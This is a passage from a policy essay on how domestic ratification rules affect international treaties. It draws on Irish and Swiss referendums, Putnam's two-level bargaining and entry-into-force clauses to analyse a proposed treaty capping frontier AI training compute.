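Foreign inspection alone probably would not require an Irish referendum. Ireland already admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it implemented by an ordinary law in 1997. Data center inspectors could work under similar rules, and Irish courts could hear complaints.

Ireland is more likely to need a referendum if an international agency could tighten the limits later. In the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Pringle v Government of Ireland and Others*, a 2012 case about the eurozone's rescue fund, the chief justice restated the principle from *Crotty* that only the people can agree to give up control of foreign policy, even in part. The court still allowed the government to join the fund without a referendum, because the treaty set out a defined policy and limited what Ireland had to pay. A fixed cap on training runs looks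 similar, but an agency that could lower the cap by majority vote, as in the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, looks much more like something that needs the people's consent.

Ireland would probably not need a referendum if the EU alone concluded the agreement under its existing powers, because the Irish constitution already protects measures that EU membership requires. If the agreement were mixed, meaning that member states also had to ratify it, a lost or postponed Irish vote could keep it from taking full effect across the EU.

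Denmark has more flexibility than Ireland. It also held a referendum on the patent court, in May 2014, and 62 percent voted "yes", but it needed that vote only because fewer than five sixths of the members of parliament supported the bill. An Irish government would have to hold a referendum even if every member of parliament agreed.

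## Switzerland: popular votes on treaties and the double majority

In December 1992, Swiss voters refused to join the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to countries outside the EU. The government negotiated seven narrower agreements instead, and voters approved them in May 2000. This route was slower than that of Denmark and Ireland, which held second referendums on treaties their voters had refused.

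Joining the EEA required a majority of both voters and cantons, the 26 states of the Swiss federation, while the seven agreements needed only a majority of voters. Swiss politicians are now arguing about which rule should apply to a new package of agreements with the EU, and the choice could decide whether it passes.

### Which treaties go to a vote

Article 140 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* requires a popular vote with a double majority before Switzerland joins an organization for collective security or a supranational community. The same requirement applies to any constitutional amendment, including one that a treaty makes necessary.

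Under article 141, voters can demand a vote on three other kinds of treaty:

- treaties of unlimited duration that Switzerland could not terminate
- treaties that provide for joining an international organization
- treaties that contain important legislative provisions or require a new federal law

This optional referendum takes place if at least 50,000 voters or eight cantons request it within 100 days of the official publication of parliament's decision. Otherwise, parliament's approval stands. In the referendum, a majority of the national vote is enough to approve the treaty. The signature threshold is low, at less than 1 percent of the electorate. The former Dutch law required signatures from more than 2 percent within six weeks.

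Both kinds of vote are binding, and neither has a turnout quorum.

### How small cantons can outvote the country

In a double-majority vote, 20 cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote each, which makes 23. A treaty needs at least 12, because an 11.5 to 11.5 tie counts as a refusal. Zurich has about 1.6 million people and Uri about 38,000, but each has one vote.

Fourteen of the smaller cantons hold 11.5 votes, just enough to block a treaty, but have less than 18 percent of the population. If 51 percent of voters in each of these cantons opposed a treaty and 60 percent of voters elsewhere supported it, the treaty would fail with about 58 percent of the country in favor. Even if nobody elsewhere opposed it, bare majorities in the 14 cantons could block it with about 9 percent of the country's voters. That extreme case will not happen, partly because the 14 include Neuchâtel, Jura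 and Basel-Stadt, which usually favor closer ties with Europe. But smaller differences between cantons have mattered several times.

| Vote | National "yes" | Cantonal votes, for and against | Double majority required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations, 1920 | 56.3% | 11.5 to 10.5 | Yes | Approved |
| Free trade with the European Communities, 1972 | 72.5% | 22 to 0 | Yes | Approved |
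| United Nations, 1986 | 24.3% | 0 to 23 | Yes | Refused |
| European Economic Area, 1992 | 49.7% | 7 to 16 | Yes | Refused |
| Seven agreements with the EU, 2000 | 67.2% | 21 to 2 | No | Approved |
| United Nations, 2002 | 54.6% | 12 to 11 | Yes | Approved |
| Schengen and Dublin agreements, 2005 | 54.6% | 11 to 12 | No | Approved |

The last two votes had almost the same national result. Switzerland joined the United Nations by a margin of one cantonal vote. Three years later, it joined the EU's systems for open borders and asylum only because parliament had not required a double majority (Schmid 2024, *Das «ungeschriebene» obligatorische Staatsvertragsreferendum*).

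The League of Nations vote was even closer. Schmid, a Swiss constitutional lawyer, reports that supporters won Appenzell Ausserrhoden by 191 votes. If 96 supporters there had voted no, the cantons would have split 11 to 11, and Switzerland would have stayed out of the League even though 56 percent of voters supported joining.

### The refusal of 1992

The EEA agreement would have given Switzerland free movement of goods, services, capital and people with the EU's members. In return, Switzerland would have taken on much existing EU law and been expected to adopt later changes, under the supervision of a new authority and court. The government had applied for EU membership in May 1992, which helped opponents present the EEA as a first step toward membership.

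On December 6, 50.3 percent voted no, on a turnout of almost 79 percent. The margin was about 24,000 votes, so fewer than 12,000 people could have reversed the popular vote by switching sides. The agreement would almost certainly still have failed, because only the six mostly French-speaking cantons and the two half-cantons of Basel had voted yes, and supporters needed five more cantonal votes.

The other countries were able to go ahead without offering Switzerland anything. In March 1993 they signed a protocol that took Switzerland out of the agreement, and the EEA began on January 1, 1994, a year later than planned.

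### Seven agreements tied together

Formal talks on a replacement began in December 1994 and lasted four years. The result covered free movement of people, technical barriers to trade, public procurement, agriculture, research, and land and air transport.

| | European Economic Area | Seven agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Most of the single market | Seven subjects; no general freedom to provide services |
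| New EU law | Switzerland expected to adopt it continually | Mostly no duty to adopt it; the two sides agree on updates |
| Supervision | A common authority and court | Mostly joint committees of Swiss and EU officials |
| Form | One treaty among 19 countries and the European Communities | Separate agreements between Switzerland and the EU |
| Swiss vote | Double majority | National majority |

These changes answered the objection that Switzerland would have to keep adopting rules it had no vote on. The government also won over trade unions with new measures to protect Swiss wages, and it could limit immigration from the EU for several years.

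Opponents collected enough signatures to force a popular vote. According to Schmid, parliament had rejected a proposal to require a double majority. The agreements would have won a double majority anyway, since only Schwyz and Ticino voted against them.

The seven agreements took effect on June 1, 2002, nine and a half years after the refusal and two years after the Swiss vote on them. The agreement on free movement of people was mixed, so all 15 EU countries had to ratify it, and the other six could not take effect until they did. Switzerland therefore got part of what the EEA offered more than eight years after its neighbors got nearly all of it.

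#### The guillotine clause

The EU did not want Switzerland to keep the agreements it liked and drop free movement. So the two sides agreed that all seven agreements would take effect together, and that if either side terminated one, all seven would lapse six months after the notice. The Swiss call this the guillotine clause.

Parliament put the seven agreements into a single decision, so voters had to accept or refuse them together. The agreement on free movement first ran for seven years, and in 2009 Swiss voters had to decide whether to continue it and extend it to Bulgaria and Romania. Under the clause, a refusal to continue it would have ended the other six agreements too. Almost 60 percent voted yes.

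A harder test of the clause came in 2014, when voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment to limit immigration. The EU refused to renegotiate free movement. In 2016 the Swiss parliament passed a law without the quotas the amendment required, largely to avoid losing all seven agreements. The clause had protected the treaties, but many of the amendment's supporters felt that parliament had ignored them.

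If governments split a frontier AI treaty into several agreements, as Scher and colleagues expect, a similar clause could help by stopping a legislature from approving the easy parts and refusing the rest. But one refusal would then block all the linked agreements, so negotiators should probably leave warnings about AI incidents out of them.

### The package now before parliament

In March 2026 the government sent parliament a new package of agreements with the EU, which updates several existing agreements and adds new ones on electricity, health and food safety. Switzerland would have to keep adopting EU rules in the areas covered, and there would be a procedure for settling disputes. The package therefore brings back part of what voters refused in 1992. This time the government has divided it into four decisions, according to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat übergibt EU-Vertragspaket dem Parlament*,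 so voters could accept the main part and refuse the electricity agreement, for example.

The government wants an optional referendum on the EU package. On September 30 the Council of States, the chamber that represents the cantons, rejected this by 23 votes to 17, with three abstentions. cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden* reports that the chamber then approved two ways of requiring a double majority. The first is to declare the package exceptional enough to need a double majority. The second is to add an article to the constitution, because constitutional amendments always require a double majority.

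In the National Council, the larger chamber, the political institutions committee wants a double majority, but the foreign affairs committee, which leads on the package, voted 15 to 10 on November 18 for the optional referendum. The full chamber will debate the package later in December. Parliament cannot finish it this year, and the popular vote will probably take place in 2028, according to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*.

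#### Does the constitution require a double majority?

The package does not obviously fit any of the cases in article 140. Supporters of a double majority therefore rely on an unwritten rule for treaties so important that they rank with the constitution itself. Schmid traces the three usual precedents and finds them weaker than politicians tend to assume:

- In 1920 the constitution had no rule on treaty referendums. Parliament handled membership of the League as if it were a constitutional amendment.
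- In 1972 the government admitted that the law did not require a double majority for the free trade agreements. It held the vote anyway, largely because it had promised one. A minister later described this as a fall from grace.
- In 1992 the government again found that the written rule did not apply, but Switzerland was amending its constitution for the EEA in the same vote, and that required a double majority in any case.

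Voters added the written rule on supranational communities and collective security in 1977. During the debate, a member of parliament said the government had confirmed that the list was complete, and the committee's French-speaking spokesman agreed. In 1998, however, ministers and the Council of States wanted to keep the exception for extraordinary treaties. An attempt to write that exception into the constitution failed in 2021, when the National Council declined to take it up.

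The history favors the government, but its opponents have a second argument that does not depend on the unwritten rule. The immigration amendment of 2014 also forbids treaties that conflict with it. Andrea Caroni, a member of the Council of States, argues that the package's new rights of free movement conflict with it. Schmid told a parliamentary hearing in March that he also saw a contradiction and proposed the additional article to resolve it, according to cash.ch's *Das Ständemehr zum EU-Paket wird zum Zankapfel*. The Council of States' foreign affairs committee replied that the package created no new right of residence that would contradict the constitution. If Caroni and Schmid are right, the ordinary rule on constitutional amendments already requires a double majority.

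Both sides know that the choice of majority could decide the outcome. Blick's *Ständerat will Ständemehr beim EU-Deal!* cites a rule of thumb that a treaty needs roughly 55 percent of the national vote to win a majority of the cantons as well. The votes of 2002 and 2005 fit it closely. A package that won 53 percent would therefore pass if it needed only a popular majority, but would probably fail if it also needed the cantons. Daniel Jositsch, who opposed the double majority in the Council of States, called it a schoolboy trick to defeat the agreements. Its supporters replied that a treaty reaching this far into Swiss law needs the cantons' consent. Both may be right, but it is awkward that politicians who have already taken sides on the package also choose the majority it needs.

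### Switzerland and the AI convention

The Council of Europe convention on AI has raised no such dispute so far. The government decided on February 12, 2025, to ratify it and signed it on March 27, but it has to change Swiss law before ratifying. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, lists transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment as the subjects of the new law. The government had planned to have a draft ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, but the consultation is now due in spring 2027.

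Existing Swiss law covers only part of what the convention requires. Companies and federal bodies must already assess some risks to personal data. But an AI system can threaten people's rights without using personal data, and existing law does not fully cover harms such as discrimination by private companies, according to *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of briefing papers from the Swiss justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz).

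That need for a new law almost certainly opens the convention to an optional referendum under article 141. The government has not yet announced one for the convention. Swissinfo's *Bundesrat startet Vernehmlassung zum Hochseeschutzabkommen* (2026) reported that the government has announced that a UN treaty on protecting the high seas, which also needs a new Swiss law, will be open to an optional referendum. Parliament may also approve a treaty and the accompanying changes to Swiss law in one decision. A campaign against the AI law could then defeat the convention too, even if its organizers did not object to the convention.

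After the consultation, the government must revise the draft, and both chambers must approve it. Citizens then have 100 days to collect signatures for a referendum. Switzerland therefore looks unlikely to ratify before the second half of 2028, and a referendum would add several months. Unless the other signatories are just as slow, Switzerland will probably not provide one of the four ratifications the convention still needs.

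### Which vote would an AI inspectorate need?

Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and members of parliament want the government to use it to promote independently verified minimum standards for the most capable models. The government is willing to accept their motions, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. Standards in a political declaration would not need a popular vote, but a treaty with an inspectorate would be open to at least an optional referendum, because it would create an international organization and require new Swiss laws.

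Inspections alone would probably not require a double majority. Switzerland accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes international nuclear inspections, without one. The government did not consider even the EEA agreement's authority and court supranational enough to require a double majority under the written rule.

An agency that could tighten the limits by majority vote, as in the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would be harder to classify. Swiss lawyers usually call a body supranational if it is independent of its members, decides by majority, can bind people and companies directly, and has broad powers. The agency would probably not meet this definition, because its field would be narrow and governments would still have to enforce its decisions on companies.

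The same draft's "protective actions" against countries outside the treaty could cause more trouble. If members promised to act together against such a country, by force if necessary, the treaty would look much like an organization for collective security. The comparison is weaker because the draft permits force but does not oblige every member to join in. Opponents in neutral Switzerland would still make the comparison, and parliament could order a vote requiring a double majority for political reasons, as it did in 1972.

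Drafters could make Swiss approval easier by setting the limits in the treaty text and leaving out military enforcement. For most AI treaties, a Swiss refusal would matter mainly to Switzerland. But the test-ban treaty names Switzerland among the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect, and an AI treaty could include a similar list. If the Swiss vote then required a double majority and turnout were 50 percent, about 250,000 voters in the right cantons could, in the extreme case, keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere.

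## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Switzerland took more than seven years to approve a replacement for the agreement its voters refused in December 1992, while Danish voters reversed their 1992 refusal in eleven months. The table compares these two refusals with eleven others. Months run from the refusal until the refusing side approved what came next, unless the entry gives another end point. The treaty's text stayed the same in the first five rows.

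| Who refused, and by what rule | What was added | Legal form | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish voters, Maastricht Treaty, 1992; majority that included 30% of the electorate | Four exemptions | Decision of 12 governments | 11 | Approved |
| Dutch voters, Ukraine agreement, 2016; advisory, with a 30% turnout quorum | Six points on what the agreement meant | Decision of 28 governments | 14 | Ratified |
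| Irish voters, Treaty of Nice, 2001; simple majority | Assurances on neutrality | Political declarations and an Irish constitutional clause | 16 | Approved |
| Irish voters, Treaty of Lisbon, 2008; simple majority | A Commission seat and guarantees | Decision of 27 governments, later a protocol | 16 | Approved |
| Wallonia, trade agreement with Canada, 2016; majority of the regional parliament | Interpretations and promises | Joint instrument and declarations | Half a month to signature, 116 to approval | Mostly applied since 2017 |
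| European Parliament, bank data, 2010; simple majority | Checks on American searches | New agreement | 5 | Approved |
| US Senate, Treaty of Versailles, 1919; two thirds needed | Separate peace with Germany | New treaty | 23 | League began without the United States |
| French and Dutch voters, EU constitution, 2005; simple majority, advisory in the Netherlands | Most of the same changes under another name | New treaty | 30 to signature | Approved by parliaments |
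| Swiss voters, European Economic Area, 1992; double majority | Seven narrower agreements | New treaties | 89 | Approved |
| Most industrial states, Law of the Sea, 1982; each declined to ratify | New mining rules | Second treaty overriding the first | 147 to the new text | Most joined, but not the United States |
| European Parliament, anti-counterfeiting agreement, 2012; simple majority | Nothing | None | 5 | Abandoned |
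| US president, Kyoto Protocol, 2001; no Senate vote | Forest credits for other holdouts | Decisions of the parties | None | In force without the United States |
| US Senate, test-ban treaty, 1999; two thirds needed | Nothing | None | 325 so far | Not in force |

Governments usually settled a refusal faster when they kept the text unchanged. Four of the five refusals settled this way ended within 16 months, and the fifth, Wallonia's, delayed the signing by only two weeks. A new text generally took years, because everyone who had approved the old one had to start the approval process again. The bank-data agreement was an exception, partly because it had only two parties and one of them urgently wanted access to the data again.

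The legal weight of the additions mattered less than one might expect. Both treaties passed, even though Denmark's exemptions were binding on the other governments and the declarations Ireland received in 2002 had no binding force.

The United States never reversed any of its four refusals. It was also the country best able to do without the treaties it refused. Danish and Irish voters had to consider their place in a union on which their economies depended, but American senators faced nothing comparable in 1919 or 1999.

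These thirteen cases are a biased sample. Nine involve European integration or the EU's own agreements, and all thirteen are refusals that people noticed. Negotiators who expect a refusal often soften the text or abandon the agreement before anyone votes, and those cases rarely become famous. An AI treaty between two rival powers would resemble the American cases more than the European ones.

### Negotiating at two tables

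*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) is political scientists' standard account of how domestic politics limits diplomacy. In it, a national leader negotiates at two tables at once, one with foreign governments (Level I) and one with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home whose approval the leader needs (Level II). A country's "win-set" is the set of deals that would win approval at home, and an agreement can succeed only if it falls within every side's win-set.

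Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centers. Sixty senators would accept a treaty with at least 10 inspections, 70 would accept one with at least 20, and 90 would accept one with at least 35. China's leaders would accept any number up to 30.

| Votes needed in the Senate | Fewest inspections that would pass | Deals both countries would approve |
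|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 10 to 30 |
| 67 | 20 | 20 to 30 |
| 85 | 35 | None |

If the negotiators split the difference, requiring a two-thirds Senate vote instead of a simple majority raises the result from 20 inspections to 25, which is better for the United States. But if the Senate needed 85 votes, there would be no treaty.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval that a deal needs in practice, whether or not anyone votes. The Japanese military had this role in 1930, when Japan was deciding on a naval treaty. His theory therefore also applies to China, although its leaders would probably decide among themselves before signing.

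Legislators compare a treaty with having no treaty. The less they would lose without one, the fewer deals they will accept. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and bargain harder, which fits the four American refusals. On frontier AI, a senator who expects the United States to stay safely ahead without a treaty has little reason to accept any cap, while one who expects companies to lose control of their models might accept a rather bad treaty. Evidence about the danger could therefore win more votes than a better-drafted treaty.

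A divided country may be able to accept more deals than a united one. Putnam shows this with percentages that can be applied to an AI treaty. Suppose that one version covers only civilian models and another also covers military ones. In a legislature, 45 percent would accept only the civilian version, 45 percent would accept only the broader one, and 10 percent would accept either. Each version then has 55 percent support, so negotiators can choose between them. But under the Senate's two-thirds rule, both versions would fail.

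Putnam also distinguishes governments that choose to break a promise from those that cannot keep it because ratification fails. He calls the second case "involuntary defection". Other countries may find it hard to tell which has happened. If an American president signed a cap and lost the Senate vote, the Chinese government might suspect that the president had never tried hard to win it.

### Does a hard ratification rule help a negotiator?

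The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators gain power when they plainly cannot make concessions. American diplomats tried this in the 1970s by repeatedly warning Panama that a new canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

Some research supports Schelling. Meunier and coauthors attribute the EU's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the limits its institutions place on its negotiators. Koenig, Daimer and Finke (2008) describe referendums as a powerful way to win concessions in talks on European treaties. But ten governments announced referendums on the European Constitution, and two of those votes stopped it. By announcing a referendum, each government may have strengthened its own position but made the treaty more likely to fail.

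Both sides can also face difficult votes at home. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, notes that earlier formal models generally gave only one negotiator a domestic constraint. When Tarar's model constrains both, a version of Schelling's claim still holds if one side's constraint is high and the other's is low. An American president facing the Senate and a Chinese leader facing an obedient committee seem to fit this case, although the Chinese military or Communist Party might impose limits that outsiders cannot see.

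Governments can also respond to a ratification rule that is hard to meet by attempting less. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) describes how they wrote the Treaty of Amsterdam with great caution after the difficult ratification of Maastricht. The treaty passed with little public attention.

The American record only partly supports Schelling. American negotiators used domestic limits to win looser rules on companies in the Council of Europe's AI convention and softer wording in the Paris Agreement. But in its 1997 climate resolution, the Senate asked for something other countries had already ruled out, so the resolution gained nothing at Kyoto. Even when other countries made concessions, the United States often did not ratify. The full Senate, for example, has still not voted on the 1994 changes to the Law of the Sea.

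A hard rule seems to help most when the other side needs the country's participation and believes that a better offer would pass. China would have good reason to doubt that a better offer would pass in the United States. It could protect itself by making any concession lapse unless the United States ratified, as EU governments did when they gave the Netherlands assurances about Ukraine.

### Should other states accommodate a refusal or hold firm?

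Concessions can persuade one country to stay but also encourage others to ask for the same. *The Accommodation Dilemma* (Walter 2021) studies this problem in popular votes against existing international commitments. If the other governments accommodate the voters' demands, they keep much of the benefit of cooperation but risk "contagion", meaning that voters elsewhere will try the same thing. If they hold firm, they discourage imitation but may lose the cooperation altogether. The choice is hardest when the risk of contagion and the potential loss from ending cooperation are both large.

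Walter compares seven referendums in which voters challenged international commitments. In 1982 Greenland voted to leave the European Communities, which let it go on friendly terms. Few other places were in its position, so others were unlikely to follow its example. When Swiss voters demanded immigration quotas in 2014, the EU refused to renegotiate free movement because many of its own members might have wanted the same exception. After the Brexit vote, the EU made some concessions to Britain but none on its core principles.

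Iceland fits the theory less well. In 2010 its voters rejected a plan to repay Britain and the Netherlands for deposits in a failed bank. Walter's framework predicts that the two governments would hold firm, but they first offered better terms. Icelanders rejected those too, and the governments went to court and lost. The theory generally fits the seven cases well, but this is only modest evidence for it, because the cases are few and Walter rated the risks in each already knowing the outcome.

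Voters in the other countries face the same choice. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, reports survey experiments in seven settings, including Turkey's attempt to block Sweden and Finland from joining NATO, and British and Swiss efforts to keep favorable access to the EU's market. People became less willing to compromise after reading that concessions would encourage more such behavior, and more willing after reading about the downsides of a tough response. When they read about both, the effects were weaker, but worries about reputation and imitation tended to have the stronger influence.

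The results held only for people who thought the other country was behaving badly. That limits how far the results apply to a refusal to ratify, since a state that declines a new treaty breaks no promise. Walter's study of referendums also leaves out votes on new agreements, such as the Dutch vote on Ukraine. When a country rejects a new agreement, the other parties lose benefits they had hoped for, not ones they already have, so they may find it easier to hold firm.

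In a new treaty, a concession to one country can still lead others to ask for the same. Russia asked for more forest credit after Japan and Canada had received theirs. Walter expects concessions to spread more when a weak state wins them than when a strong one does, because other countries conclude that they could win the same. By that reasoning, accommodating the United States in an AI treaty would be less risky than accommodating Switzerland. But China would consider itself an equal of the United States, and if the Senate won an exemption for military models, China would almost certainly want one too.

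Voters may also reject an agreement because they expect the other side to renegotiate. Walter, Dinas and colleagues, in *Noncooperation by Popular Vote*, surveyed Greeks the day before their 2015 referendum on bailout terms. Those who thought a "no" would force Greece out of the euro were more likely to vote "yes" than those who expected new talks. Governments that want a treaty ratified therefore have a reason to rule out renegotiation before the vote, even though they often have a reason to renegotiate if voters reject it.

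### How long ordinary ratification takes

Even treaties that nobody refuses can take years to enter into force. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, measured the time from signature to entry into force for more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies that invest abroad. They then estimated how features of the two countries affected the chance that a treaty would take effect after a given delay.

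About half of the treaties took effect within two years of signature. At the end of 2005, a quarter of all signed treaties, more than 600, were still not in force. All 15 of Japan's treaties and 56 of Hungary's 58 were in force, but more than a third of Russia's 71 were not. Brazil had ratified none of the 14 it had signed.

Heavier legal requirements, such as approval by two chambers or a supermajority, delayed ratification. Broader political limits on a government delayed it only under some conditions. Ratification was faster when political systems were open and predictable, and when governments could better foresee obstacles. American negotiators told the researchers that they expected their treaties to pass, so failures usually surprised them. For an AI treaty, this suggests that negotiators should talk to senators early, and that an opaque approval process in Beijing could cause delay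 even without a public vote.

Governments can also change their minds between signing and ratifying. *Bilateral Investment Treaties* (Ye 2016) argues that states reassess a treaty's costs after signing it, as they see investors bring claims under other treaties. With AI, a legislature would have much more news to react to. A serious accident could speed up ratification, while a foreign breakthrough could persuade senators that restraint had become too dangerous.

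Investment treaties are only a rough guide, because they have two parties and attract little public interest. A frontier AI treaty would get more attention from leaders but also more opposition. Leaders can move much faster when they are frightened enough. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in 1963, about two months after it was signed and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to ratify it first.

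### Three entry-into-force clauses for a cap on training

If governments sign a treaty capping AI training runs and the US Senate refuses to approve it, whether the treaty can still take effect depends on its entry-into-force clause and, under some clauses, on where the world's AI chips are.

According to the latest figures from the research organization Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

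#### Any 20 states

The treaty could take effect without the United States. No single state could block it or demand much in return for ratifying, because another state could ratify instead.

An agreement without the United States would restrain few of the leading developers. If China also stayed out, the parties would have at most 18 percent of the compute. They could enforce the cap in data centers on their own territory, including American-owned ones, but American companies could do their largest runs at home. If China ratified, the parties' share could reach 28 percent, but Chinese developers would have to stop while their American rivals continued, so Beijing would probably wait.

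The parties might still have some influence over the United States through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. But these countries rely on American military protection, so they would be reluctant to withhold supplies to enforce a treaty that the Senate had refused.

#### A named list that includes the United States and China

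The Senate's refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone. The Senate could then ask for changes, but China could refuse them, because the treaty would also need China's ratification. Any other listed state that had not yet ratified could make demands too.

In the meantime, the treaty would restrain nobody, apart from the weak duty of signatories not to defeat its purpose. But China could safely ratify before the Senate voted, because it would not be bound unless the United States was too. If the treaty instead took effect once 20 states had ratified, China could be bound without the United States.

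The list of states that must ratify before an agreement takes effect needs to be short. If each state has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify is 81 percent for two states, 35 percent for ten, and about 1 percent for 44, the number in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Real decisions are not independent, but each added state is still another possible holdout.

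A list of only the United States and China has a different weakness, which is that developers elsewhere could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped without making others stop, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in other countries fairly soon after the treaty started.

#### A set share of world compute

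The method used for the Kyoto Protocol gives very different results here, because one country has most of the compute.

| Threshold | Could the United States block it alone? | Could China block it alone if the United States ratified? | What follows if the Senate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | No | The others could start it without China if they held together |
| 25% | No | No | China could block it, and so could any other state with more than 3% |
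| 55% | Yes | No | It could not start |
| 91% | Yes | Yes | It could not start |

Kyoto's threshold of 55 percent would give the United States a veto, and even let it meet the threshold alone, but would give China no veto. China would get one only if the threshold were above 90 percent, and then a group of smaller states with just over 9 percent between them could also block the treaty. If the aim is to require both countries to ratify, naming them in the treaty is much simpler.

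A low threshold would let the treaty take effect after an American refusal but would hardly restrain American companies. At 25 percent, China would hold nearly all the remaining leverage and could ask for access to chips or weaker inspections in return for ratifying. If the other parties agreed, the treaty would cap Chinese developers and most of the smaller ones, but not the largest.

The answer also depends on how the shares are calculated. An Epoch AI estimate for May 2025, based on the performance of large computing clusters, gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15, leaving 10 percent for everyone else. If the threshold were 15 percent and the United States refused, China could block the treaty under these figures but not under the newer ones.

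Drafters would have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner. Five American companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. China would also have to decide whether to declare smuggled chips, which made up about a third of the country's compute through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

Kyoto's fixed table of emissions prevented later disputes, but a table of compute would quickly become outdated. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the table would cover only about an eighth of existing compute after 27 months.

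### Ratification against the pace of AI

Chip sales are only part of the problem, because a fixed cap also loosens as training becomes more efficient. The next table combines Epoch AI's growth rate with an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. It assumes both trends continue.

| Delay | Example | Growth in quarterly sales of AI compute | How much more compute a model at the cap would have needed at the start |
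|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Second bank-data agreement | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 11 months | Denmark's second vote | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 16 months | Ireland's second votes | 3.4 times | 4.3 times |
| 27 months | Council of Europe convention since it opened for signature | 7.9 times | 12 times |

If a treaty spent two years in ratification before one country refused it, and a second vote took another 16 months, a model trained at the compute cap would by then match one that had needed about 39 times as much compute when the treaty was signed.

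Waiting is also a problem for a country that wants to show restraint early. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If American companies honored a cap from the day of signature and Chinese companies did not, the lead could disappear in less time than even the Danish solution took to prepare. A president would find that very hard to defend to the Senate.

If the cap were set only when the treaty took effect, it would be up to date, but legislatures would have to approve the treaty without knowing its most important number.

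### Acting before ratification, and updating without it

#### Provisional application

A US president might be able to apply a cap provisionally without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law to make companies comply.

Opponents object that provisional application presents legislators with a fait accompli. They have a point, since the bank-data agreement and the trade agreement with Canada were both applied before all the parliaments concerned had voted.

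But provisional application can also give legislators better information. Wallonia, for example, could look at almost nine years of trade before its second vote. Two limits would answer much of the objection. The arrangement could expire on a fixed date, as the Law of the Sea arrangement would have after four years. It could also end automatically when a required legislature voted no, without notice from the government. The second limit would make an early Senate vote risky, but supporters of a treaty can't fairly ask for the Senate's consent and then ignore its refusal.

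#### Interim commitments

Leaders can also make political promises until the treaty is ready, for example to allow no training run more than twice as large as the biggest so far. Such promises can work, as they did after the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and President Jimmy Carter agreed to free American oil prices. West Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before Carter acted. Putnam notes that Carter could easily have backed out by then but kept his promise because breaking it would have done political damage at home and abroad.

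Carter stayed in office long enough to keep his promise, but a promise about AI might have to survive a change of president. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that American treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Nyarko argues that the Senate process takes political effort, so a president who uses it shows a stronger commitment. Presidents may also choose treaties for the subjects on which the country is already most committed, which would make the procedure look more powerful than it is. Either way, Beijing would be sensible to trust an interim promise less than a ratified one.

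Interim commitments bypass consent less than provisional application does, because a later government can drop them without breaking the law.

#### Annexes that the parties can update

A treaty can put its technical limits in an annex and let the parties change them by a decision. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does this. Its parties can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party after six months. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

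An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. The parties could decide among themselves to change the number of operations allowed in a training run, while a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research, would go back to legislatures for approval.

The objection is that legislators would be approving a number that someone else could later replace. President Reagan made a similar complaint about the Law of the Sea treaty. In Ireland, such an open-ended power could require a referendum. Supporters can reply that legislators consent to the procedure and often delegate technical limits to agencies at home. That reply is persuasive if the original treaty sets firm bounds, but much less so if a council of foreign governments could lower the cap to any level it chose.

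The bounds could not be very tight. To keep capability constant while the compute needed for it falls to a third each year, the parties would have to cut the cap at the same rate. Permission to lower the cap by a factor of ten would last about 25 months before senators had to vote again, and permission to lower it by a factor of 100 would last a little over four years, or about one presidential term.
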